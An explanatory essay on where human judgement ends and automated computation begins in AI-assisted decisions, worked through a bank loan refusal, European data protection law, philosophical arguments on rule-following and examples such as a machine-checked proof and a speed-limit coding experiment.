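# Where Human Judgement Ends and Automated Computation Begins in AI-Assisted Decisions

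## Judgement, computation and the steps of an AI-assisted decision

People and software reach an AI-assisted decision together. A program computes something about a person from their file, and a member of staff then grants a loan, pays a benefit or offers an interview. Many laws, company policies and system designs assume that people judge and machines only carry out instructions. This division is easier to write down than to find in a working process, as an ordinary loan application shows.

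Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She earns 6,000 euros a month and has one late payment on her credit file. Two days later she receives a refusal letter. The seven steps between the bank's lending policy and that letter form a *decision chain*.

1. Policy. The bank's credit committee resolves to lend to people with "sufficient income and a sound payment record".
2. Code. A programmer turns that sentence into instructions for a computer. Sufficient income becomes "at least three times the monthly repayment", and a payment counts as late after 30 days.
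3. Score. A statistical model takes in the application and the credit file and produces a probability that the applicant will fail to repay. For her it is 12%.
4. Cut-off. A risk manager has set the line at 10%. Anyone above it gets a recommendation to refuse.
5. Summary. The loan officer's screen shows "high risk", the figure of 12% and one reason, the late payment. It does not show why the payment was late, because nobody has asked her.
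6. Sign-off. The officer, who has forty files to clear, reads the screen and presses "confirm".
7. Letter. A program fills in a template and sends it.

### Who refused the loan?

The loan officer decided very little, though his name is on the letter. By the time the file reached him, a programmer had defined what counts as late and a risk manager had set how much risk is too much. With a cut-off of 15%, the applicant would have had her loan. The weight of one late payment against a good salary came from records of old loans, and perhaps nobody at the bank could say what it is.

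Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, calls this sort of case partly automatic because a bank employee makes the decision using an AI system's credit assessment. He adds that an organisation is behind every AI decision, having chosen to use AI for the task, and that it often deploys a system for which others have already made many of the important choices. The list of candidates should therefore include the managers who bought the scoring model and the people who built it.

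In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a credit score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes scores for lenders, one of which refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual contractual decisions. The CJEU rejected this division and held that producing the score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the German court had found that banks refuse almost all applicants whose scores are too low. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank would generally be unable to give one. The ruling concerns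 what an agency owes an applicant under one article of one law, so it leaves open who judged OQ in any deeper sense. Still, it places a decision at step three, before a loan officer has opened the file.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts instead by asking whether a person had already settled the outcome. Its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, includes the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards it accepts. When the system rejects a card, it is applying a decision a human has already made. But when a lettings platform weighs someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, the ICO says the system is "making a judgement about the person".

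The ICO also holds that designing or building a system does not in itself count as human involvement in its decisions. This is consistent with the card example if the test is whether the earlier human choice fixed the outcome of the case at hand. In both cases a person did something beforehand and then left, but the card rule fixed the outcome, while nobody who built the scoring model had decided what should happen to an applicant with an income of 6,000 euros a month and one late payment.

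Part of the trouble is that the word "decided" covers several things. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates them. Forming a judgement means arriving at a view of what is happening, what matters and what to do about it. A decision is the act that commits the organisation. Authority is permission to perform that act, and accountability is the duty to explain it to somebody who can question it. By these definitions, the loan officer has the authority and takes the decision, but most of the view he signs was formed before he saw it.

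Hill opens with a chain much like the bank's. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the analysis into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, yet the approval may rest on poor grounds because a doubt or a condition was lost along the way. Hill offers a theory and does not measure how often this happens. Even so, the possibility makes it harder to locate the judgement by looking for the person who got it wrong. At the bank, the programmer, the risk manager and the officer may all have done their jobs properly, even though the cause of the late payment never entered the process.

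### The terms

*Judgement* means settling a question that the existing rules and facts do not settle, and being answerable for the answer. Suppose neither the lender's policy nor a loan applicant's file settles whether one late payment makes her payment record unsound. A loan officer who decides this, and who has to defend the decision if the applicant complains, is exercising judgement.

A decision can meet the first half of that definition without meeting the second. A score of 12% with a cut-off of 10% in effect determines that the late payment matters enough to refuse her, but there may be nobody who answers for that particular conclusion. Much of the argument over machine judgement is about cases like this.

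Other writers define judgement differently. The ICO describes a lettings system as making a judgement, and its use of the word doesn't depend on answerability. Liu (2026), in *LERA*, a proposal for the design of automated systems, uses the word only for deciding whether an action should go ahead at all, and separates this from optimisation, the search for the best result under goals that somebody has already set. In the loan example, judgement belongs at the sign-off on Liu's usage and at the score on the ICO's, so two people can agree on every fact about the bank and still disagree about whether a machine judged anyone.

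A *mechanical procedure* is a list of steps that someone can follow exactly without insight into what they are for. Logicians use a stricter version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out in four conditions:

- The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody slips.
- A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
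- It demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from that person.

This definition mentions a human being because "computer" was once a job title. Before electronic machines, many thousands of people did calculations by rote for a living.

Checking that 6,000 euros is at least three times the monthly repayment is a mechanical procedure. Working out the 12% is also mechanical, though less obviously so. Given the model's weights and enough time, a clerk could do the sums by hand and reach the same figure without knowing that it concerned a loan. Whether a procedure is mechanical depends on how someone carries out the steps, not on where the steps came from or whether following them is a good idea.

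*Discretion* is legal authority to choose among several lawful outcomes. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines it almost the same way for public authorities, as a power to choose the most appropriate of "several legally admissible decisions". A bank is not a public authority, but the law generally leaves it free to approve this applicant, refuse her or offer her less, and the bank can pass some of that freedom to its officers. If the officer may approve anyone with a score of up to 15%, he has discretion over her case. But he can have discretion for years without exercising judgement, if he just presses "confirm" on every file. The programmer who settled on 30 days did exercise judgement, although nobody had given him any authority over loans.

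*Intent* means the goals and criteria that a person has settled before the machine acts. The credit committee's intent is to keep defaults low without any use of postcodes. The system's actual objectives may differ from that intent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the scope of the EU's AI Act, distinguish a system's intended purpose from its internal objectives. Some internal objectives are implicit, meaning that no developer stated them. They may arise from the training data, and an observer can only deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. A model meant to predict default might in effect favour people who resemble the bank's earlier customers, though the committee never asked for that.

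A program is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same input. A deterministic scoring program that gives the woman's file 12% will give 12% again if the bank reruns the file unchanged. This is useful because somebody can rerun a disputed case. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) requires the policy checks in its software design to be deterministic so that an organisation can replay last week's cases under a new policy and see what would have changed. Determinism does not show that humans wrote the rule, because a model trained on data can be just as repeatable once its developers freeze it. If they let it keep learning in use, the same file may get a different score next month.

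A *learned model* is a program whose mapping from input to output comes at least partly from data, rather than being written entirely by people. To build the bank's model, developers collected thousands of past loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", and ran a training procedure that adjusted the weights until the scores fitted the records. The developers chose the data and the procedure, but the training set the weight of a late payment. The Commission draws a similar contrast between AI systems and software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". However, it also counts expert systems as AI, including those that run entirely on knowledge that human specialists wrote down, which are not learned models in the sense used here.

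### The "human-machine intent boundary"

The whole question could be called the "human-machine intent boundary", meaning the place in the chain where the goals and criteria that people settled stop determining the outcome and something else takes over. The phrase has no settled technical use, and writers use its parts differently. For McCann, an intent is a piece of data in which a program proposes an action, such as sending a refusal letter to a certain applicant. A separate layer of software then allows the action, denies it or suspends it until someone outside authorises it. Daniel Hardman, writing about user interfaces and digital identity, uses "intent boundary" for the point at which an outsider no longer knows enough about what somebody intends. The bank, for example, knows what sum the woman asked for but not whether she would have taken half.

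*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) proposes that the boundary can move from case to case, rather than always separating the first five steps from the sign-off. It falls wherever the process needs a value that only interpretation of the particular situation can supply. In the loan, that value might be whether the late payment was excusable. Files with no late payment would then go through without an officer, and this one would reach him with a specific question, which is a clearer job than "review the application". Under the proposal, rule writers would also state when the action is justified, where the rule fails, and which fact somebody must establish before deciding between the two. The bank's rule could be to refuse over a late payment unless another bank's error caused it, and to find out the cause first. This seems a real improvement on a general instruction to keep a human involved,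 but it depends on someone having noticed beforehand that the cause matters.

### Two ways to forbid machine judgement

A *ban on machine judgement* is any rule that reserves judgement for people and leaves machines only execution. The worry behind such rules is older than current AI. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should never make important decisions. A strong ban forbids any machine component to judge at any step, while a weak ban requires a person to make the final decision, whatever machines did before it.

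Under the strong form, the bank can keep the income check, because people set the threshold and the program only compares two numbers. The bank has to drop the score, or at least change it, because no person decided how much a late payment should weigh. Under the weak form, the bank can keep every component, provided that the loan officer makes the final decision.

Each form has a difficulty in its wording. If judging includes being answerable, and no machine is answerable to anyone, then no machine ever judges and the strong ban forbids nothing. To have any effect, the ban must rely on only the first half of the definition and forbid any component to settle a question that people have left open. The weak form is too easy to satisfy on paper, because an officer who confirms forty refusals in an hour has formally made forty final decisions.

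European data protection law is nearer to the weak form. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with their explicit consent. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The UK version is more permissive. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D, in its chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, have allowed most such decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

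The GDPR's recitals and the ICO's guidance both list the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. If the bank removed the loan officer from step six, its refusal of the woman's application would therefore come under either law. If he stays, whether the law in Britain covers the refusal depends on whether his involvement is "meaningful", the word used in Article 22A. In the EU, it also depends on how strongly the bank draws on the score.

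## Whether judgement can be separated from following rules

A strong ban on machine judgement works only if someone can distinguish a component that applies a rule from one that settles what the rule left open. This is easy for the bank's income check but not for the 12% score. There is also an old dispute about whether applying a rule differs in kind from settling what it leaves open.

### The case for a clean line

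Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, illustrates rule-following without judgement with a human computer, a clerk who works from a book of rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". Someone changes the book whenever the clerk starts a new job. A digital computer stores the book as a table of instructions and is built so that it necessarily follows them correctly and in the right order. The clerk may be clever, but that cannot affect the result. If the bank's lending policy were a book like this, any two clerks would reach the same answer on any application, and an applicant who objected would have to take it up with whoever wrote the policy.

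The definition's key condition is that a mechanical method needs no insight, intuition or ingenuity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition is left unexplained. The informal idea of a mechanical procedure is therefore defined in terms of the abilities it is meant to exclude. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing offered an exact replacement, under which a method is mechanical if an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape can carry it out. The American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed a definition that looked quite different but picked out the same functions. Every later attempt has picked out those functions too, which is a large part of why logicians trust these definitions.

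The exact version does not help the bank, because every program on the bank's computers, including the scoring model, counts as mechanical. What it does not count as mechanical are problems that no mechanical method can solve, such as telling, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether it is provable, and nobody thinks that excusing a late payment is a problem of that sort.

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was troubled by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he separates deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his view, is calculation that can eventually be programmed. Choosing comes from judgement and draws on compassion and wisdom, which he thought computers would always lack. Comparing an income with a loan repayment would be deciding, and giving a second chance to somebody who once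 paid late would be choosing.

Weizenbaum recalls that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He therefore draws the line between human judgement and computation partly on moral grounds, so progress in AI doesn't refute it and a regulator can't find it by examining the machine.

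In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls the work of present systems "reckoning" and keeps "judgement" for deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and fits the situation at hand. On his account, someone who judges takes their own descriptions to be about a world that can prove them wrong, and cares whether it does. An officer who wonders whether the late-payments field in the bank's model is right is treating it as a description of something that happened to somebody. Smith thinks that neither older rule-based AI nor machine learning judges in this sense, though he doesn't reserve judgement for human beings on principle.

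It is hard to tell whether a system cares. Current language models readily flag records that look wrong. Someone who shares Smith's view can answer that this is only more reckoning. That may be true, but then the distinction between reckoning and judgement no longer depends on anything a bank could observe.

### A rule for applying a rule

The classic argument against cleanly separating judgement from following rules is in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant asked how anyone knows that a particular case falls under a general rule. If the answer is always another rule, then applying that rule requires a further rule, and so on without end. For the loan, this regress might run as follows.

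1. The bank's rule is to lend to people with a sound payment record. The applicant has one late payment, so somebody has to settle whether her record is sound.
2. The bank adds a rule that a record is sound if any late payment had a good excuse. Now somebody has to settle whether she had one.
3. The bank adds that an excuse is good if the cause was outside the borrower's control. Suppose her employer paid her late, but she had savings she could have used. Somebody has to settle whether that was outside her control.
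4. The bank could add a rule about savings. It would contain words of its own, and somebody would have to fit those to her case as well.

If applying a rule always required a further rule, a lender could never finish deciding on a loan. At some point a person has to see that the case falls under the rule without relying on another rule. Kant called this ability judgement. He thought people could sharpen it with practice and examples but could not acquire it from instructions, and he observed that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still make mistakes in applying them.

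A programmer could reply that the chain can end with a measurement. If a record is unsound whenever a payment arrives more than 30 days late, a program only has to compare two dates. This does stop the regress, and banks could automate very little without it. It works because the programmer has replaced a question about excuses with a question about dates, and comparing the dates cannot settle whether the replacement was fair. Kant's argument therefore allows mechanical steps, but it rules out a chain that is mechanical all the way back, in which nobody ever judged what sort of case the rule was for.

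Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the problem in arithmetic. A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. He has understood the instruction as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, then 4". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. If following a rule always meant interpreting it, any action could be made to fit the rule. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people with shared training do.

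This undermines the idea that people can follow rules purely mechanically. Somebody has already taught the clerk who needs "no insight" to apply the rules as everybody else does. The implications for machines are less clear. A computer doesn't interpret its instructions, since its circuits just pass from one state to the next. But whether those states count as adding 2 or as a fault depends on what people are using the machine for.

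Wittgenstein also differs from Kant in ending the regress with a shared practice rather than an individual talent. Loan officers who have worked together for years may agree on which late payments to forgive without being able to state the rule. If a program trained on their decisions forgives the same payments, it's an open question whether the program has learned the practice or only reproduces its results.

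The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed what looks like a compromise, in which officials apply a rule in clear cases and have discretion in debatable ones. In a 1958 essay he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where officials have to choose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature of rules *open texture*. He thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they would want in the ones they missed.

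The compromise of automating the core and sending the penumbra to a person appeals to system designers, but the American legal scholar Lon Fuller raised the main objection to it in 1958, in a reply to Hart's essay. Fuller imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's hard to say whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for. At the bank, six missed payments look like a core case of an unsound record until somebody learns that the lender's own system failed to collect them. Because a case can look clear when it isn't, a system that sends only the unclear cases to an officer must first determine which ones those are.

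Hart's distinction between core and penumbra is still useful despite Fuller's objection. Most people whose records show six missed payments did miss them, so the distinction is a reasonable way to plan for ten thousand applications. It is not a reliable guide to any single application.

### Judgement as information processing

Turing agreed that it appears impossible to write rules of conduct that cover every eventuality, but he rejected the conclusion that people must therefore be doing something no machine could. He gave the example of a driver whose rule is to stop at a red light and go at a green one. A fault may show both lights together, and any rule for that fault may cause some new difficulty later.

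Turing separated "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously act on, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People could lack a full set of rules of conduct and still be governed entirely by laws of behaviour. An observer could not easily show that no such laws exist. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from its earlier ones. An officer with no rule for excusing late payments might therefore still be a mechanism, and Kant's and Hart's arguments do not rule this out.

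The economist Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, turned that possibility into a research programme. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic from the 1910s. It used rules of thumb to look for promising steps instead of trying every possibility. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) Simon distinguished "programmed" decisions, for which an organisation has a routine, from "non-programmed" ones, which are new or badly structured. He treated these as two ends of a continuum and expected computers to progress from the first towards the second.

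His best evidence about expert judgement came from chess. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Simon let players look at a board for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. Strong players did much better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but hardly better when the pieces were placed at random. This suggested that the experts were recognising familiar patterns rather than relying on a better general memory. By 1987 Simon described good intuition and judgement as analysis that has become habit and quick recognition. On this view, an officer who "just sees" a bad risk is matching the file against thousands of earlier ones, and a model fitted to thousands of earlier loans does something broadly similar.

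That is persuasive about recognition, but chess comes with its goal already fixed. Hill makes the same point about Simon's earlier theory of bounded rationality, which explains choices by people's limited knowledge and computing capacity. AI may relax some of these limits, Hill argues, but leave others in place, including the need for someone to specify the objectives. Simon would probably not have objected, since *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) describes reason as an instrument that helps people reach their goals but cannot choose those goals for them. Some economists who divide decisions into prediction and judgement put the boundary in roughly the same place. Even on a thoroughly computational account of judgement, therefore, the credit committee still has to decide how many defaults it would accept in order to lend to people with one lapse.

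### Arithmetic and insight

Whether a process looks mechanical depends largely on how closely one looks. A clerk might take an afternoon to work out the 12% by hand, using a simple model with fifty inputs. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. At ten seconds each, one billion would take the same clerk more than 300 years without sleep, but the work would be just as mechanical.

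Each step of the program is only arithmetic, but that doesn't settle whether the program exercises judgement. Nobody would find judgement in a single nerve cell of the loan officer either. Turing compared the search for the "real" mind to peeling an onion, in which people strip away each function that has a mechanical explanation and may find nothing inside the last skin. He admitted that this was no proof, only a recitation "tending to produce belief", but it explains why "it's only arithmetic" is a weak argument. Arithmetic describes the steps, while judgement, if there is any, belongs to a description of the whole.

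The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a useful example because finding the proof and checking it were separate jobs. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with Anthropic's model, Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference.

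The checking was mechanical. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small piece of code, the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to look for gaps. This doesn't require understanding what a prime number is. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran independent checkers over the whole proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese account, reports that one accepted it in under 28 minutes and another in a little over three. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the day after its release, in a statement that appears in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

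Alpöge started looking for it in earnest on 6 October, tried several approaches, and broke through on 15 November by combining different methods. Neither he nor Claude had instructions for which methods to combine. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with the idea of setting the length of a chain of constructions known as theta lifts to the square root of a quantity in the argument. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the finish.

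Turing described this division of labour in 1950. A logical system permits many next steps at every stage, and he wrote that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", even if both are sound. Lean can catch invalid steps, but it can't help a reasoner choose better among the valid ones.

Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938) complicates this. It divides mathematical reasoning into intuition, which is making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which is arranging propositions and diagrams to reduce the need for intuition. Turing then pointed out that someone can list everything a formal logic can prove and search the list, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience". A program could write out every possible Lean file, shortest first, and check each one. Since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists,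 the program would reach one after a finite number of steps, without any insight. But a 100-character keyboard can produce 10^200 different strings of 100 characters, so this search would take far too long. Alpöge and Claude supplied a way to skip almost all of it.

Claude's share of the work was multiplication and addition at the lowest level, but as mathematics it would have taken a person great insight. It is hard to credit all of that insight to Alpöge, who admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who said after the check that no human yet understands the proof.

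Insight is slightly different from judgement, though. The axioms of mathematics had already settled whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and the hard part was finding a proof. The bank's policy, by contrast, does not settle whether one late payment makes a record unsound, and no kernel can check the officer's answer. Even in the mathematics, the kernel could not check everything. Lean will accept a faultless proof of the wrong statement, so Sutherland also had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and that the proof did not assume its own conclusion.

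### Whether a machine can judge what ought to be done

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) considers whether people have a right to a human decision. Her subject is "normative uncertainty", or uncertainty about what one ought to do. No axioms settle such questions, and the uncertainty can remain even when all the facts are known. A bank might know why the payment was late and how likely the applicant is to repay, and still not know whether it would be right to refuse her. Cox writes, "Machines cannot make normative choices", but she spends most of the article arguing against both of the usual sides.

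Those Cox calls humanists want human decision-makers because modern AI is too opaque for its decisions to be explained. They want the reasons that justify a decision to be the reasons that produced it. Cox replies that a good human judge often fails this test too. The loan officer, for example, might think refusal is probably right but approve the loan because refusal would be a grave injustice if he were wrong. If he then writes "payment record sound" on the file, he justifies the approval without describing how he reached it. Cox's claim is about courts, where people most expect explanations, and it does not depend on judges being biased or hiding bad motives. It removes one supposed advantage of human decision-makers, but it doesn't make an opaque score any easier to challenge.

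Cox's machinists, the opposing side, hold that complaints about bias or dignity amount to a demand for a better decision, whether it comes from a person or a machine. She quotes the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who says that the judgements that seem missing from a machine's decision "have already been embedded into a classifier" before anyone uses it. Cox accepts that people make choices in advance, but she objects that asking for a "better" decision assumes knowledge of what better is. Without that knowledge, a designer who wants to proceed has to pick the most plausible theory and build it in, and she shows two ways this goes wrong.

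A court might give one theory of the law a 51% chance of being correct and its rival 49%. If the likelier theory permits a ruling for either party and the rival permits only a ruling for the plaintiff, then both theories permit a ruling for the plaintiff. But a machine built only on the likelier theory may rule for the defendant.

The other failure is to ignore how serious each mistake would be. Suppose the favoured theory has a 90% chance of being right, and on that theory a ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake. On the rival theory, which has a 10% chance, a ruling for the defendant would be a huge one. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a huge one as 100, the expected severity is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for a ruling for the defendant and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows the favoured theory still rules for the defendant. Cox warns that this calculation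 is often impossible, because rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, or on any scale, and she says nobody has a general solution.

She would therefore ask how many cases to settle at once, rather than whether a human or a machine should settle them. Someone who builds a conventional system settles thousands together. That can be sensible, just as drivers do well to decide in advance never to swerve for a squirrel, even though that rule serves them badly when they meet a kangaroo. Courts exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. A lender has both kinds of case, with many ordinary applications and a few that nobody planned for.

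Her argument against picking one theory seems sound, but it counts against rigid people as much as machines. A credit committee that orders its officers to refuse everyone above 10% has also picked one theory. The flat statement about machines has less support. It fits a scoring model with fixed weights better than a language model that can read the whole file and set out the case for and against the applicant. Cox partly admits this. She discusses designs in which the machine starts out uncertain about what people want, acts cautiously and asks, and she suggests that judges could use language models to test their principles, provided they watch for flattery and false confidence. The disagreement is then more about who commits to an answer than about whether a machine can reason towards one.

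Kant's regress also arises here. Someone who is unsure which theory is right may also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and then needs a method for choosing a method. Cox briefly mentions this problem and suspects it is less serious than it looks, because different methods may converge on the same answer.

### Three tests applied to the loan

Turing wanted a system of logic to show plainly which steps use intuition and which are purely formal. A bank might likewise want to know which steps in its decision chain involve judgement, and it could apply three tests to each step. The first counts a step as judgement if its output is not produced by a mechanical procedure. The second counts it if it settles a question that the rules and facts left open. The third counts it only if somebody has to defend the conclusion. The table applies all three tests to five cases, two of them hypothetical: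 a bank that tosses a coin to decide on borderline applicants, and an officer who telephones the applicant, hears about her employer and makes up his own mind.

| Is this judgement? | By how it is produced | By its function | By who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income check | No | No | No, people answer only for the threshold |
| Score of 12% against a cut-off of 10% | No | Yes | No, nobody answers for the weight of the late payment |
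| Coin toss for borderline cases | No | Yes | No, a manager answers only for using a coin |
| Officer confirms without reading | No | No | Yes |
| Officer telephones, then decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three agree about the easy cases, the income check and the telephone call, but disagree about everything in between.

The production test handles the score poorly, because every step is arithmetic even though no person decided the result. Albert and Brown (2024) propose a version for learned systems in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (*iudex* is Latin for judge). They argue that a machine makes a judgement once its output goes beyond its initial programming and is in that sense unintended by its creators. This would cover a weight for late payments that nobody chose. The EU's AI Act uses a related criterion, whether a system infers its outputs.

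But it is hard to say when a program has gone beyond its programming. In 1950, Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if they already describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules that govern the learning stay the same. On that reading, a learned model never goes beyond its programming. The threshold also gives some odd results. Albert and Brown expect self-driving cars to stay within their programming and so to need little oversight, whereas Cox treats a car that cannot avoid a collision as the standard example of a moral choice.

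The function test handles the score better. It fits the SCHUFA case, in which a low score nearly always led to a refusal, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what goes on inside a machine. Hill argues similarly that AI takes part in an organisation's thinking whenever its outputs affect how the people deciding see the situation, whether or not the system understands it, but that this doesn't entitle the system to authorise anything. The test's weakness is that a coin toss can settle an open question as firmly as an officer can, yet nobody would say that the coin had judged the applicant. Someone who looks only at function therefore needs a further reason to treat the score differently from the coin, such as that the score responds to the applicant's record.

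If judgement lies with whoever is answerable for a decision, then the judgement behind a coin toss belongs to the manager who chose to use the coin. This test also gives the applicant somebody to complain to, which may be what she most needs. Its worst result is the case of an officer who confirms forty files without reading them, because the test places judgement at the step that involves the least thought.

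A step counts as judgement, as defined at the outset, only if it meets the tests of both function and answerability. This rightly excludes the coin and the unread confirmation. The score meets only the test of function. For that step to be judgement in the full sense, the bank would need someone to find out how much weight the model gives to one late payment and be prepared to defend it.

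## Turning a written rule into a program

The income check is the step in the bank's decision chain that is easiest to defend as pure execution. A bank that wanted to obey a strong ban could try to build the whole chain from such checks, without any learned model. But someone would still have to turn the credit committee's written rules into instructions that a machine can run.

### One sentence, two programs

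Suppose the committee adds the rule "Refuse applicants with irregular income" to its policy. The applicant's 6,000 euros a month is an average. Her employer pays her 5,000 a month and a 12,000 bonus every December, or 72,000 a year. Two programmers code the rule separately, and each program reads her last twelve months of bank statements.

- The *variation test* refuses anyone whose income in any month differs from their monthly average by more than 25%. In December she received 17,000 euros, nearly three times her average, so the program refuses her.
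- The *shortfall test* refuses anyone whose income in any month falls more than 25% below their average. For her the limit is 4,500 euros and her worst month was 5,000, so she passes.

The programmer who wrote the variation test can appeal to the ordinary meaning of "irregular". The programmer who wrote the shortfall test can reply that a lender only needs to worry about months when a borrower can't pay, and a bonus doesn't cause those. Neither misread the policy or made a programming error, and both programs are deterministic. The committee never said which test it wanted, probably because nobody on it was thinking about bonuses.

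More choices follow the definition. Suppose the applicant changed banks in March and the statements show no income for that month. If the program counts a blank as zero, she fails the shortfall test too, but if it skips the month, she passes. The program could also stop until somebody has seen her March payslip, which is close to what *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* recommends. Stopping is slower than using a default value, and a programmer in a hurry will be tempted to leave it out.

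Rounding can change the result for people near a limit. If another applicant's worst month is 74.6% of his average, a program that rounds to the nearest whole percentage before comparing it with the limit lets him through, while one that compares the unrounded figure refuses him.

The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose a third programmer decides to ignore bonuses, and the loan would cost 1,800 euros a month, so the bank's income rule requires 5,400. If the program removes the bonus at the start, the woman's income is regular but too low, at 5,000. If it checks the amount first and removes the bonus only before checking regularity, she passes both tests.

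The program also needs exceptions. A parent who took two months of unpaid leave last year fails the shortfall test unless somebody anticipated leave and wrote an exception for it.

Speed limits and vote-counting rules have hardly any vague words, but they cause similar trouble to the word "irregular". "Irregular" is an obvious example of Hart's open texture, so it would be fair to blame the committee for choosing such a vague word.

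### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US military academy at West Point, with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, presented an experiment on automating speed limit enforcement. Their paper is titled *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). The researchers recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and compiled a second dataset of the speed limits. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, then had two weeks to write software that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

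The programmers worked in three groups. One had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third received a written specification checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, along with a spoken briefing on it, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor took one reading a second and a car spent a total of five minutes over the limit, in two stretches, a program could issue 300 tickets, one for each reading, or two, one for each stretch. It could also issue none if its author allowed a tolerance of a few miles an hour.

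The speed limit is a number, and a speeding charge usually requires no proof of what the driver intended. But a police officer with a speed gun takes only a reading or two, so lawmakers never had to say whether five minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds. They also never had to deal with hills, where the Prius went over the limit even with its cruise control set at the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be lenient. Anyone who automates such a law has to build in leniency deliberately or do without it. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow drivers a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

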